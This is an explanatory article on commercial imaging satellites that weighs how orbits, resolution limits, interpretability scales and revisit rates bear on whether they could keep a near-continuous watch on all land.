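# Commercial satellite revisit and resolution: how close they come to a near-continuous watch on the Earth

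## Imaging satellites and the question of a continuous watch

Commercial imaging satellites are privately owned spacecraft that photograph the Earth's surface. Their owners sell the pictures to farmers, insurers, mapmakers, newspapers and armed forces. There were only a few of these satellites in 2000, but there are now hundreds, and together they photograph most of the world's land nearly every day. This growth has led to the bolder idea that nobody can build, clear or move anything large in the open, anywhere on land, without a satellite recording it and someone finding out within days.

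### Orbits, swaths and viewing angles

Nearly all imaging satellites of this kind fly in low Earth orbit, which NASA's *Orbits* puts at roughly 160 to 2,000 km above the ground. A low orbit brings the camera close enough for sharp pictures, but the satellite also has to move fast. The San Francisco company Planet Labs (Planet) says its small Dove satellites fly 525 km up and circle the Earth in about 90 minutes. At that rate the point beneath a Dove moves across the ground at more than 7 km a second, so a town is under the camera for only a few seconds.

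During each 90-minute orbit, the Earth's rotation carries the equator about 2,500 km east beneath the satellite, so each pass crosses the equator about 2,500 km west of the previous one.

A Dove's path is tilted 98 degrees to the equator, which takes it almost over the poles. With the right combination of height and tilt, such a path becomes a sun-synchronous orbit, in which the satellite crosses each latitude at about the same local time every day. NASA's *Catalog of Earth Satellite Orbits* gives the example of Terra, a research satellite that crosses the equator over Brazil at about 10:30 in the morning and, 99 minutes later, over Ecuador or Colombia, where the local solar time is also about 10:30. Apart from seasonal changes, the sun is therefore at about the same angle in every picture of a place, so an analyst comparing two pictures is less likely to mistake a moved shadow for a change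 on the ground. However, satellites that share a crossing time all see a place at the same hour of the day, which is a drawback for a continuous watch.

A satellite's swath is the width of the strip it images as it passes. The current Doves have a swath of about 32.5 km, but successive passes are 2,500 km apart at the equator. A daily picture of all land therefore needs a fleet, however good each satellite is. Covering the gap at the equator within a day would take roughly 80 Doves, spaced so that each photographed the strip next to its neighbour's, with no overlap and no breakdowns. Fewer would be needed towards the poles, where the tracks converge.

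A satellite's camera can also look to the side. The point directly below the satellite is the nadir, and any view away from it is off-nadir. Maxar's *A unique perspective*, a page from the American operator whose imaging business now trades as Vantor, describes the trade-off. A satellite that can tilt can reach more ground on each pass, so it gets more chances to photograph a given place, but the slant stretches each pixel and reduces detail. In May 2020 Maxar's WorldView-3 photographed Washington, D.C., from near Bermuda, about 1,200 km away. The camera was looking about 62 degrees off-nadir, and the image still had a resolution of about 70 cm. Slanted views can also show things that a vertical view misses, such as a tunnel entrance or the lettering on the side of a ship.

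A satellite that can tilt photographs a narrow strip of ground, but it could have photographed any part of a much wider corridor. When a company advertises how often its satellites can return to a place, it usually means how often the place falls within that corridor.

### Monitoring satellites and tasked satellites

A monitoring satellite, such as one of Planet's Doves, images everything it passes over. ESA's *PlanetScope*, a page named after the brand of the Doves' imagery, describes the fleet as constantly "on", with no need for customers to plan or order a picture. A tasked satellite points at places that someone has chosen in advance. Planet's SkySats work this way. According to Planet's *SkySat*, the customer decides when and where to take the picture, and the satellite swings from one target to the next, imaging a strip less than 6 km wide at 50 cm per pixel.

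Planet's *What's the Difference Between Monitoring and Tasking Subscriptions* describes monitoring as an annual subscription to an area. Tasking costs $12 per square kilometre if Planet may choose when to take the picture, and $40 if the customer reserves a time window and accepts the weather during it. The smallest order is 25 square kilometres, so a single picture costs at least $300.

This distinction matters more for a continuous watch than any difference between cameras. A tasked satellite photographs a place only after someone has thought of it. Monitoring satellites also record places that nobody had any reason to care about, so when something turns up in one of them, there is an earlier picture for comparison. Their images are less detailed, however. Planet gives the Doves' resolution as 3 m on one page and 3.7 m on another, so one Dove pixel covers as much ground as 36 to 55 SkySat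 pixels.

### From single satellites to fleets

For decades, only governments operated imaging satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* (January 2002) recounts that the American CORONA satellites began photographing the Soviet Union on film in 1960. In 1972 the United States launched Landsat 1, a civilian satellite for studying crops and the environment, with a scanner that had a resolution of 80 m. Congress tried to commercialize Landsat in 1984, but a dispute arose over who should pay for new satellites. France had more success with SPOT 1, launched in 1986, which took black-and-white pictures at a resolution of 10 m. The Congressional Research Service counts SPOT as the first commercial remote sensing satellite.

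The *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992* gave American companies their opening by setting up a procedure for licensing private operators. According to Maxar's *Celebrating 30 Years of the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act* (2022), the first licence went to WorldView Imaging in January 1993. After several changes of name and owner, that firm's business is now part of Vantor. A 1994 presidential directive clarified what a licence would allow, and applications multiplied.

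The satellites came slowly, and several failed. EarlyBird lost power five days after its launch in 1997. Ikonos, the first success, was launched on 24 September 1999. It weighed 1,600 pounds (about 725 kg) and took black-and-white images at 80 cm, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Celebrating IKONOS* (2019). QuickBird 1 failed to reach orbit in 2000, but a successor reached it the following year. In September 2001 Orbimage lost its OrbView-4 in a failed launch and filed for bankruptcy protection. A few months later, the Congressional Research Service reported that no owner of a commercial imaging satellite was making a profit and that the industry depended largely on purchases by the federal government.

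Planet, which three former NASA employees founded in 2010, took the opposite approach and set out to build many small, cheap satellites. Each satellite, called a Dove, measures about 10 by 10 by 30 cm, weighs around 5 kg and consists mostly of off-the-shelf parts. eoPortal's *Planet*, an entry in a catalogue of satellite missions, lists four prototypes launched in 2013, two in April and two in November, one of which failed to deploy. A batch of 28 followed in January 2014. Many of the early Doves flew in the orbit of the International Space Station, which never passes over northern Canada, northern Russia or Antarctica, and they lasted only 12 to 18 months before falling back into the atmosphere. A failed launch destroyed 26 Doves in October 2014, and another destroyed eight in June 2015. Orbimage had gone bankrupt over one satellite, but Planet built and launched more after these losses.

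Planet launched 88 Doves into sun-synchronous orbit in February 2017 and 48 more that July. Each of these satellites imaged a strip about 25 km wide, so it took about 100 of them to cover the equator in a day. By November, more than 140 were operating and together producing 1.4 million images a day, according to SpaceNews. Each Dove weighed 5 kg, so the fleet weighed about as much as the Ikonos satellite.

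Planet announced in *Mission 1 Complete!* (2017) that it had achieved its founding aim of imaging the Earth's entire landmass every day. Its technical documentation describes the coverage more accurately as "near-daily" and as including "nearly all" landmasses, because the Dove satellites need the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon and reach no farther than 81.5 degrees north or south, depending on the season.

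Others have since built fleets. Morić's *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification* (2022) surveys 300 optical and radar systems that were operating in September 2021. A chart in NewSpace Index's *Optical Earth Observation Constellations* (2026) lists 699 Doves launched by the end of July 2026, many of which burnt up long ago, and 190 satellites of the Chinese Jilin-1 fleet. Permyakov's *Statistics of Earth Remote Sensing Satellite Launches and Industry Trends in 2025* counts 403 mainly civilian Earth-observation satellites launched in 2025 alone, but this figure includes weather satellites and satellites that track ships by radio.

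### What would count as a near-continuous watch

Here, a near-continuous watch means that a person or program notices new human activity anywhere on land within a few days of its start. "Anywhere" includes places that nobody has listed for monitoring. A picture that sits unopened in an archive does not count as noticing. The delay includes the wait for a good picture, then the latency (the time from taking an image to its reaching a user), and then the time until a person or program examines the image.

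This is much less than live video. Some satellites do watch one side of the Earth continuously, from geostationary orbit about 36,000 km above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn, so it stays over one spot. The American GOES weather satellites send new data every few minutes. But geostationary orbit is nearly 70 times as far from the ground as a Dove is. At that distance, the same camera would produce pixels about 200 m wide instead of 3 m, and a large factory would fill only one or two of them. Satellites in low orbit can film in detail, but only briefly. A SkySat video lasts between 30 and 120 seconds and covers about 1 by 2.5 km.

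Commercial satellites can photograph a few known sites many times a day. *War is getting harder to hide from space*, a June 2026 article in Scientific American, reports that Vantor's 10 satellites can revisit a priority site 15 times in one day and that, at best, a customer has the picture 15 minutes later. An analyst who follows an airfield this way will soon know that the bombers have left, but will learn nothing about a new runway in a stretch of desert that no customer has asked to see. Much of the imagery that reaches the news, including the pictures of damaged Iranian bases in 2026, shows places where people already had reason to look, so it is weak evidence about everywhere else.

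The best-known forecast of this trend goes further than a near-continuous watch. Koller (2019), of the American research organisation the Aerospace Corporation, argued in *The Future of Ubiquitous, Real-Time Intelligence* that large satellite fleets, better communications and artificial intelligence were together leading to a "GEOINT singularity" (GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence), at which the general public would have overhead imagery and information in near-real time. Breaking Defense's *GEOINT Singularity* (2019), reporting on an Aerospace Corporation study of the idea, concluded that anyone would soon be able to see the US armed forces' troop movements and secret test sites. Scientific American judged in 2026 that the world had not quite reached the singularity. A near-continuous watch could exist without it, because such a watch allows a delay of days and does not require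 public access, so a single government, company or AI system might have it alone.

### The argument in six premises

The case for a near-continuous watch can be put together from what the people quoted so far and the satellite companies assert, though none of the people quoted lays it out step by step. It depends on six premises, all of which must hold, and the watch on any given place is only as good as the weakest premise there.

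1. Satellites image all land. The Doves photograph nearly every landmass about once a day, and nobody has to choose where they look.

2. Usable views come often enough. A usable view is an image in which the place of interest is lit, free of cloud and sharp enough to interpret, and a watch with a delay of a few days needs one of these every few days. Supporters can point to the sheer number of cameras. Morić has calculated, as Scientific American reports, that all commercial satellites working as one "superconstellation" could image every spot on the planet every few hours.

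3. The views are sharp enough to show human traces. At 3 or 4 m per pixel nobody expects to see a person. The claim is that people who do anything substantial leave larger marks, such as a clearing, a track, a row of roofs or a patch of disturbed soil, and that these show up.

4. Something examines every image. At one minute per picture, the 1.4 million images that Planet took each day in 2017 would have kept about 2,900 people busy in eight-hour shifts. The premise therefore rests on software. Koller already counted on artificial intelligence for the analysis, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Data Centers In Space?*, a podcast with Planet's chief executive Will Marshall, presents AI and satellite imagery as converging into a "planetary intelligence" that analyses pictures of the Earth in real time.

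5. A suspicious spot can soon be seen more closely. The usual name for this is tip-and-cue: a coarse detection by one sensor directs a sharper one to the same place. Planet markets its two fleets as such a pair, with the Doves to catch a change and the SkySats to inspect it.

6. An AI could receive and direct all this. Customers' programs can already search Planet's catalogue, order images and download them with no person involved. Vantor's Sentry platform, as Permyakov describes it, automatically coordinates the imaging of hundreds of sites by satellites of several owners and runs AI object detection on the results. An AI system with accounts at a few such companies would, on this premise, be able to take in the daily imagery of the whole land surface, decide for itself what looked odd, and send a sharper camera to check.

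## Resolution: what can be seen at each pixel size

A satellite can pass over a hut every day for years without showing it if the camera is too coarse. Operators usually describe sharpness by the ground sample distance (GSD), the width of ground that one pixel covers. Most things have to be several pixels across before anyone can tell what they are, and many need a dozen, so an analyst cannot recognise everything 50 cm wide in an image with a GSD of 50 cm.

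### Ground sample distance

The GSD is p × h / f, where p is the width of one pixel on the detector, h is the height of the satellite and f is the focal length of the telescope. ESA's *Improved resolution for SkySat data and extension of Planet data availability* (2020) reports that Planet lowered its SkySats from 500 km to 450 km that year, and that the GSD directly below them shrank from 72 to 65 cm. Both height and GSD fell by about a tenth, as the formula implies.

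The pixels in the finished pictures shrank much more, from 80 to 50 cm, mostly because of processing. A SkySat takes several short exposures of the same ground, and Planet merges them into one finer image. This recovers some real detail because each exposure samples slightly different points, but the resulting 50 cm image shows less detail than one from a camera with a true GSD of 50 cm.

Planet's newer Pelican satellites have the same gap between the ground sample distance (GSD) and the pixel size of the delivered images. Planet's *Pelican Overview* gives a swath of 8 km and a detector 12,288 pixels wide, which works out at 65 cm per pixel, but Planet delivers the images on a 50 cm grid. The gap also explains why Planet gives two figures for the current Dove model, the SuperDove, which has a GSD of 3.7 m but produces finished images with 3 m pixels.

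The finest pattern a camera can show is coarser than even the true GSD. To separate two dark stripes, an image needs a dark pixel for each stripe and a lighter one for the gap between them. *Radiometry for Nighttime Sub-Cloud Imaging of Venus' Surface in the Near-InfraRed Spectrum* (2023) therefore puts the smallest detectable feature at more than twice the GSD. A smaller object can still be detected if it is bright enough to lighten the whole pixel it sits in, but the image won't show its shape.

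### Why sharper pictures need bigger mirrors

Light spreads slightly when it passes through an opening, so a telescope turns every point on the ground into a small blurred disc. A wider mirror makes the disc smaller. By the usual convention, a telescope can just separate two points when the angle between them is 1.22λ/D, where λ is the wavelength of the light and D the diameter of the mirror. From a height h, that angle spans a distance x = 1.22λh/D on the ground, so the mirror needed for a given level of detail is

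D = 1.22λh/x

In green light (550 nm), a satellite at 518 km needs a mirror about 1.16 m across to show 30 cm detail. To show 3.7 m detail from 525 km, it needs a mirror only about 10 cm across, which is also the width of a Dove's body. The Dove is therefore about as sharp as a satellite of its size can be. To show 30 cm detail with the same mirror, it would have to fly at 45 km, in the stratosphere.

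Better camera electronics cannot turn the daily fleet into a 30 cm fleet, because the satellites have to be larger. L3Harris' *WorldView Legion Data Sheet* (2024) lists a mass of about 630 kg without fuel for each of Vantor's six Legion satellites, about the same as 126 Doves.

The formula is only a guide. According to NOAA (2022), the Korean satellite Kompsat-3A has an aperture of 80 cm and flies at 528 km. The formula gives 44 cm for those values, yet a reseller offers the satellite's pictures as 40 cm imagery. Designers can make the pixels smaller than the blur, and sharpening software then recovers some of the detail lost to the blur.

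Flying lower also sharpens the images. European Space Imaging's *WorldView Legion Data Sheet* (2021) specified 29 cm from 450 km, but Vantor flies the satellites at 518 km and gets 34 cm, almost exactly what you would expect from the change in height. Planet expects its first Pelicans to deliver up to 40 cm from 350 to 375 km. However, the thicker air in a lower orbit drags on the satellite and uses up its fuel.

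### The satellites now in service

The table gives the operators' and resellers' figures for looking straight down. The Pelican GSD is the one calculated above, and the SuperDove GSD comes from NASA.

| Satellite | Height | GSD of the camera | Pixel size as sold | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperDove (Planet) | 475–525 km | 3.7 m | 3 m | undated; in use since 2020 |
| SkySat (Planet) | 450 km | 65 cm | 50 cm | September 2020 |
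| Pelican, first generation (Planet) | 350–450 km | about 65 cm | 50 cm | November 2025 |
| BlackSky Gen-3 | 450 km | 35 cm | 35 cm | February 2025 |
| WorldView Legion (Vantor) | 518 km | 34 cm | 30 cm class | September 2024 |
| SpaceEye-T (SI Imaging Services) | 500 km | 25 cm | 25 cm | 2026 |

Planet now gives the SkySats' height as 475 km, which would make their GSD about 69 cm.

SpaceEye-T, a South Korean satellite launched in March 2025, takes pictures clearly sharper than 30 cm. Spatial Source's *Geoimage announces global access to SpaceEye-T* (2026) reports that customers in most of the world can order them, and that the satellite's operator calls it the sharpest commercial optical satellite available. In March 2025, European Space Imaging's *EUSI and Albedo Partner to Deliver 10 cm Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2025) announced that Clarity-1, which the American company Albedo had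 just launched into a very low orbit, would supply 10 cm class pictures. To see 10 cm detail from 500 km, a satellite would need a mirror about 3.4 m wide, which is wider than the Hubble Space Telescope's.

The finest commercial resolution has improved slowly. Ikonos had a GSD of 82 cm in 1999, and the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation* lists WorldView-3, launched in 2014, at 31 cm. The best commercial GSD fell by more than half in the 15 years to 2014, but by only a fifth in the next 11. SatNews was therefore wrong in May 2026 to describe BlackSky's 35 cm as a threshold previously reserved for classified government systems. Via Satellite's *Vantor Introduces New Satellite Classes for High Resolution Imaging, Frequent Revisits* (2026) describes plans for a 20 cm class.

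### Detection, recognition and identification

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US military, measured how much detail observers needed to pick out targets. He counted cycles, each a pair of one dark and one light bar that the equipment could just separate across the target. A digital image needs at least two pixels per cycle. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give the amounts at which observers succeeded half the time:

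- Detection, or noticing that something of interest is there, took 1 cycle (2 pixels).
- Recognition, or telling a tank from a jeep, took 4 cycles (8 pixels).
- Identification, or telling one kind of tank from another, took 6.4 cycles (13 pixels).

A 1974 extension of the model gives the probability of success at other resolutions. If r is the number of cycles available divided by the number needed for an even chance, the probability of success is r^E / (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r. With half the necessary cycles an observer succeeds about 11% of the time, and with double the cycles about 94%. Halving the GSD therefore raises the probability sharply when r is near 1, but changes it little when r is much larger or smaller.

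Engineers often remember the first threshold, detection, as "four pixels on target", two in each direction. Sjaardema and colleagues warn that engineers tend to forget the conditions on this rule. In a 1983 experiment, the requirement for detection rose from 0.5 cycles in a plain scene to 2.5 in a cluttered one. Observers also differ a good deal, and most models don't account for this.

Analysts of satellite pictures more often use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which American intelligence agencies developed in the 1970s. It rates a picture from 0 to 9 by the tasks an analyst could perform with it. In the IRARS Committee's *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*, an analyst can just detect a large building such as a factory at level 2 and an individual house at level 3. Telling a sedan from a station wagon takes level 6, and seeing the barbs on a wire fence takes level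 9. IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022) matches the levels to ground resolved distance, the smallest separation visible in the picture, which roughly halves with each step up the scale.

LAND INFO's *Vantor Worldview Legion 30cm Global High Resolution Satellite Imagery* rates the Legion satellites at 5.9. In IEEE's table, that corresponds to a resolved distance of a little over 75 cm, or about 2.2 of Legion's 34 cm pixels, which agrees well with the rule of at least two pixels per feature. The Doves' GSD is 11 times Legion's, or about 3.4 doublings, so a Dove picture of otherwise equal quality would rate about 2.5. By the same method, a SkySat picture would rate about 5.

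The standard equation for predicting the rating includes the image's noise and the sharpness of its edges as well as GSD (Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla, 2019, *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*). Images from two satellites can therefore deserve different ratings even if both are sold with 50 cm pixels.

### A person, a car, a hut, a convoy and a clearing

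The counts below divide the area of each object, seen from directly above, by the area of one pixel. The sizes are typical ones.

| Object | Pixels at 3.7 m | Pixels at 50 cm | Pixels at 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (0.5 × 0.3 m) | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Car (4.5 × 1.8 m) | 0.6 | 32 | 90 |
| Hut (5 × 4 m) | 1.5 | 80 | 220 |
| Ten trucks (each 12 × 2.5 m) | 22 | 1,200 | 3,300 |
| Clearing of one hectare (100 × 100 m) | 730 | 40,000 | 111,000 |

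A car fills at most 60% of one Dove pixel and usually straddles two or four. With 50 cm pixels, a car is 9 pixels long and nearly 4 wide, which is easily enough to detect it. With 30 cm pixels, it is 15 by 6, enough to start telling a car from a van. BlackSky (2025) lists pickups, vans, buses and private cars among the types its software can detect in Gen-3 images.

In a Dove image, the hut is a pixel or two of slightly different colour. At 50 cm per pixel, its narrow side spans 8 pixels, which is Johnson's threshold for recognition. At 30 cm it spans 13, his threshold for identification. However, those thresholds come from military vehicles, and a plain roof has fewer distinguishing features than a tank.

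Ten trucks 50 m apart take up 570 m of road, or about 150 Dove pixels, but each truck is only three pixels long and less than one wide. According to the IRARS Committee, detecting a tractor-trailer requires an image rated NIIRS 3.3, and Dove images rate an estimated 2.5. Someone who expected a convoy on that road might interpret a row of faint dots as one, but with 50 cm pixels anyone could count the trucks.

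The one-hectare clearing is the only item on the list that a Dove shows well, as a patch 27 pixels on a side. Its size falls between two examples in the guide, a clear-cut of more than 100 acres (40 hectares), rated 1.7, and a clearing of less than one acre (0.4 hectares), rated 3.5. The estimated 2.5 probably understates what a Dove can do here, because the intelligence agencies developed the original scale for black-and-white pictures. Doves also record near-infrared light, which leaves reflect much more strongly than bare soil does.

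By Johnson's thresholds, an object must be about 7 m across to have an even chance of being detected in a Dove picture, and about 30 m across for an analyst to recognise it by its shape. Detecting groundbreaking for a large construction site requires a NIIRS rating of 2.7, which is about the Doves' limit. Detecting a trail through forest (3.1) or a jeep track (3.3) requires somewhat better imagery. People who build a factory or clear a field therefore leave marks large enough to see in the Doves' daily pictures, but a few people who put up a hut and drive to it along an existing track do not.

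### Contrast, shadow and slanted views

All these thresholds assume that the object contrasts with its surroundings. A pixel records the average brightness of the ground it covers, so an object smaller than the pixel stands out less. Suppose a sheet of roofing 2 m square reflects 60% of the light and the soil around it 20%. The sheet fills 29% of a Dove pixel and raises the pixel's brightness from 20% to about 32%, which is noticeable on an even plain. If the roofing is brown and reflects 25%, the pixel's brightness rises by little more than one percentage point, and an analyst would not pick it out. Backgrounds can also have unexpected effects. In a 1970 experiment that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, roughly 20% more observers found vehicles among foliage than on sand.

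Shadows help reveal tall, narrow objects because they can cover more pixels than the objects themselves. When the sun is 15 degrees above the horizon, a person 1.7 m tall casts a shadow 6.3 m long, or 18 pixels at 35 cm. But the sun-synchronous satellites in the table mostly pass in mid-morning or early afternoon. On the equator at 10:30 in late March, the sun is at about 67 degrees, so the same person's shadow is only 70 cm long, or two pixels. Some BlackSky and Legion satellites fly in less tilted orbits that bring them over a place at changing hours, so they sometimes pass when the sun is low.

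A satellite loses little detail when it looks slightly to the side. Apollo Mapping, a reseller, gives Legion's GSD as 37 cm at 20 degrees off-nadir, up from 34 cm. The loss then grows quickly. At 45 degrees the ground is about 1.5 times as far away and the camera sees it at a slant, so each pixel covers about 50 by 78 cm, more than three times the area. Tilted views also pass through more haze, and buildings and trees hide whatever stands behind them. Planet keeps its standard Dove images under 20 degrees, but a tasked satellite gets many of its extra chances to photograph a place at large angles, so its advertised resolution is the best case. At those angles, a 34 cm camera performs like a 50 or 60 cm one.

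### Whether 35 cm images show individual people

Two operators have claimed that their satellite images show individual people. BlackSky announced that images from its third Gen-3 satellite showed vehicles, vessels and aircraft "as well as individual people". Maxar's *Satellite Imagery* lists "even people" among the things visible in the company's high-resolution images.

The interpretability scale sets a slightly higher standard. The IRARS Committee places the detection of a person standing apart from a group at 6.2. LAND INFO rates Legion at 5.9, and BlackSky rates Gen-3 at only "5+". Legion falls just short, since its gap of 0.3 is larger than the differences of 0.1 or 0.2 that the committee warns against reading much into. SpaceEye-T's 25 cm resolution would raise an otherwise equal image to about 6.3.

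Johnson's thresholds give a similar result. From above, a person's shoulders span 1.4 pixels at 35 cm, or 0.7 cycles, which is less than the 1 cycle usually required but more than the 0.5 that was enough in a plain scene. A person alone on a beach or an empty parade ground, with a shadow, can therefore appear as a dark speck in the right light. On a busy street or among bushes, that speck would be impossible to distinguish from other small details.

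So the claim is true only if "show" means that a person can leave a mark on the picture. An analyst could not tell that mark from one left by a post or a shrub of the same size. Making out arms and legs takes a rating of 7.3, and partly distinguishing a face takes 8.2, about two levels beyond any satellite in the table. The list of things that BlackSky's own software detects includes vehicles and vessels but not people.

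These ratings describe human eyesight, and software might do better than they suggest. Jaffe and colleagues simulated satellite cameras of differing quality, trained image-recognition networks on the results, and found that interpretability differed significantly between humans and machines. A program can detect differences in brightness too faint for an analyst to notice. But a person still covers only one or two pixels, too few to show a human shape.

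### What is visible only to someone who knows

Rating scales measure what could be seen in an image, which is different from what someone would find in it. To assign a NIIRS rating, an analyst has to imagine that the objects named in the criteria are present and judge whether they would be visible. Many criteria also specify the location. The IRARS Committee lists detecting new drilling sites "in or near a known oil field", identifying ships by type "at a known port" and detecting a harvest "in known marijuana fields". The tents named at level 5 are also in established camping areas.

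Identifying an object in a satellite image depends heavily on what the analyst already knows about the site. Two bright pixels in a Dove image of the Sahara could be a hut, a rock or a detector fault. If an informant has reported a hut at those coordinates, the same two pixels are decent evidence that it exists.

Johnson's original thresholds also leave out the search, since they apply to an observer with practically unlimited time to study the scene. A 1978 model by Lawson, Cassidy and Ratches, which Sjaardema and colleagues also describe, includes the search by making the average time to find a target proportional to the number of fields of view the observer has to check. A hut that takes ten seconds to find in the right frame would take nearly three hours to find if it could be in any of a thousand frames.

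## Revisit: how often a satellite passes and how often it takes a picture

A watch on the Earth depends on how often satellites return to a place as well as on the resolution of their pictures. Operators call this return rate revisit, but they use the word for several different things, including how often a satellite passes a place and how often it takes a picture there. A company could therefore truthfully advertise 15 revisits a day to a place it has not photographed for a month.

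### Chances, pictures and averages

In the satellite imagery industry, a revisit usually means a chance to take a picture. *Revisit rate*, a help page from the image reseller UP42, defines the rate as the number of attempts a sensor can make in a given time. The satellite takes a picture only if someone has ordered one and no other customer has priority on that pass, and cloud may still spoil the image. The revisit rate doesn't show how long an order will take, which UP42 estimates in a separate feasibility study.

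Satellites photograph a place much less often than they pass it. In *Coverage Biases in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, Musienko, Jacquet and colleagues (2025) divided the Earth into squares about 500 km on a side and counted a pass whenever a satellite's track came within 250 km of a square's centre. They compared these passes with the images in commercial archives from 2017 to 2023. For Vantor's WorldView-1, -2 and -3, the archives held between 16 and 29 images per 100 passes, depending on the satellite and the continent. The rate for any one village is far lower, because a picture anywhere in the square counts, and one picture typically covers less than 1% of the square's 250,000 square kilometres. The passes include those at night, but leaving them out would only about double the ratio.

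Satellites take more pictures of places that interest customers. Musienko and colleagues found more of the sharpest images over India and Europe than over the Sahara or Siberia. Satellites were already passing over Gaza and the border between Ukraine and Russia before the number of images of each rose. The archives showed no images of Gaza for September 2023, then a sharp rise in October, after the Hamas attack on Israel. Images of the border multiplied at the end of 2021, shortly before the invasion.

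Companies and researchers also quote averages, which can hide places that get no images. *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development* (2020) gives average revisit intervals for 200 places, half of them in Africa and half in the European Union and the United States. Each average is the number of places times 365 days, divided by the number of images. If 100 of the places got two images a day and the other 100 got none, the average would still be one day. The researchers also chose the places in proportion to population, so an empty desert had almost no chance of being chosen.

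Averages over time also hide long gaps. *A Semi-Analytical Method for Calculating Revisit Time for Satellite Constellations* (Crisp, Livadiotti and Roberts, 2018) therefore distinguishes the average revisit time from the maximum, which is the longest gap between two views of a place. If a satellite fleet photographs a site ten times every Monday and never on other days, the average interval is about 17 hours, but a building put up there on Tuesday would not be photographed for six days. The maximum matters more for a near-continuous watch.

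Companies rarely advertise how often their satellites actually photograph a given place. Planet has advertised that its 21 SkySats can revisit any point on Earth "an average 5-10 times per ...", which is the average number of chances to take a picture. UP42 now lists nine revisits a day for 15 SkySats and seven Pelicans combined. Planet's *What Is Rapid Revisit and Why Does it Matter?* calls "rapid revisit" a qualitative term and accepts that people disagree about what counts as rapid.

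### The smallest fleet that can cover the equator in a day

A Dove looks nearly straight down and photographs whatever land it crosses, so almost every chance to photograph a place produces a picture. This makes it easy to work out how many Doves are needed for a daily picture.

A satellite about 500 km up takes nearly 95 minutes to circle the Earth, slightly more than the round figure of 90 that Planet gives, so it completes about 15.2 orbits a day. On each orbit it crosses the equator twice, once in daylight and once at night, and only the daylight crossing produces a picture. With a swath of w km, it photographs 15.2 × w km of the equator in a day. The equator is 40,075 km long, so the number of satellites needed is

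N ≈ 40,075 / (15.2 × w)

| Satellite | Swath | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|
| SuperDove | 32.5 km | 81 |
| Older Dove | 25 km | 105 |
| WorldView-1 | 17.7 km | 149 |
| WorldView Legion | 10 km | 264 |
| Pelican | 8 km | 330 |
| SkySat | 5.9 km | 447 |

A sharp camera usually has a narrow swath, so daily coverage at 30 cm would take 264 Legions, more than three times the 81 Doves needed for daily coverage at 3 m. Vantor has six Legions. The 264 Legions would weigh about 166 tonnes without fuel, while the 81 Doves would weigh less than half a tonne. The swath widths come from Planet, Maxar (2024), the Polar Geospatial Center and UP42.

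These are minimum figures. In practice, strips must overlap slightly to avoid gaps, and newly launched satellites spend time in testing before their pictures reach customers. Spacing matters most. If the Doves' passes fell at random, some strips would overlap and leave gaps elsewhere, and the share of the equator missed on a given day would be e^(−c), where c is the size of the fleet divided by the minimum. With 81 SuperDoves, c is 1, and they would miss 37% of the equator. With 180 they would miss 11%, and with about 370, 1%. Planet avoids most of this waste by spacing its satellites along shared orbits, but no operator keeps the spacing perfect. Planet has reported having more than 180 satellites, about 2.2 times the minimum for SuperDoves.

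### Latitude and the tilt of the orbit

The equator is the hardest place to cover for satellites that fly almost over the poles. At latitude φ the circle around the Earth is only 40,075 × cos φ km long, so the same number of strips covers more of it. At 60 degrees, the latitude of Oslo, about 41 SuperDoves could photograph each place once a day, and 81 could do so twice a day. Musienko and colleagues counted about 12 times as many SkySat passes in a ring around the poles as near the equator, but the counts hardly varied between 50 degrees south and 50 degrees north, where most people live.

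The longest gaps vary less smoothly. Crisp and colleagues calculated them for one satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit 500 km up, assuming it can see any place from which it appears at least 30 degrees above the horizon. This requires a camera that can turn about 53 degrees to either side, which lets it reach a corridor nearly 1,500 km wide.

| Latitude | Longest gap between chances |
|---|---|
| 0° | 73 hours |
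| 5° | 84 hours |
| 10° | 61 hours |
| 20° | 37 hours |
| 30° | 24 hours |
| 40° | 36 hours |
| 50° | 25 hours |
| 60° | 14 hours |

Many of the values differ by about a day (37, 61 and 84 hours) because a satellite that just misses a place often can next see it at nearly the same time the following day. This is also why the gap can be longer at 40 degrees than at 30. The calculation counts both night and day passes, so the gaps are often longer for an ordinary camera. The 14-hour gap at 60 degrees, for instance, is only possible if both are counted.

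Small changes in height can also have a large effect on revisit. Crisp and colleagues found that the longest gap at the equator was 109 hours for a satellite at 550 km but only 35 hours for one at 700 km, even though they allowed the lower satellite to look further to the side. At 550 km a satellite makes almost exactly 15 orbits a day, so each day's tracks fall close to the previous day's, and the satellite doesn't see a place between two tracks until they have drifted across to it.

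An operator that cares mainly about the tropics can shorten the gaps between passes by reducing the orbit's inclination, its tilt against the equator. For a satellite 400 km up that must appear at least 40 degrees above the horizon, Crisp and colleagues give a longest gap at the equator of 59 hours when the inclination is 60 degrees and 25 hours when it is 20 degrees. But at the lower inclination, the satellite never passes over anywhere beyond 20 degrees north or south, and it can see only a little further by looking sideways.

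### How ten satellites offer 15 looks a day

Vantor advertises 15 visits a day for its ten satellites, but that figure depends on certain conditions. eoPortal's *WorldView Legion*, an entry written before the Legions flew, gives up to 15 revisits a day at a latitude of 36 degrees, with the sun more than 15 degrees above the horizon and a GSD anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3 m.

The choice of latitude makes the fleet's revisits look more frequent than they are over the Earth as a whole. According to European Space Imaging's *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024), four of the six Legions fly at an inclination of 45 degrees. Each of these four travels north to 45 degrees latitude, where it moves almost due east before turning south, so its passes are concentrated just below that latitude. This band contains much of the United States, the Mediterranean, Iran and northern China. Vantor's other six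 satellites are in sun-synchronous orbits.

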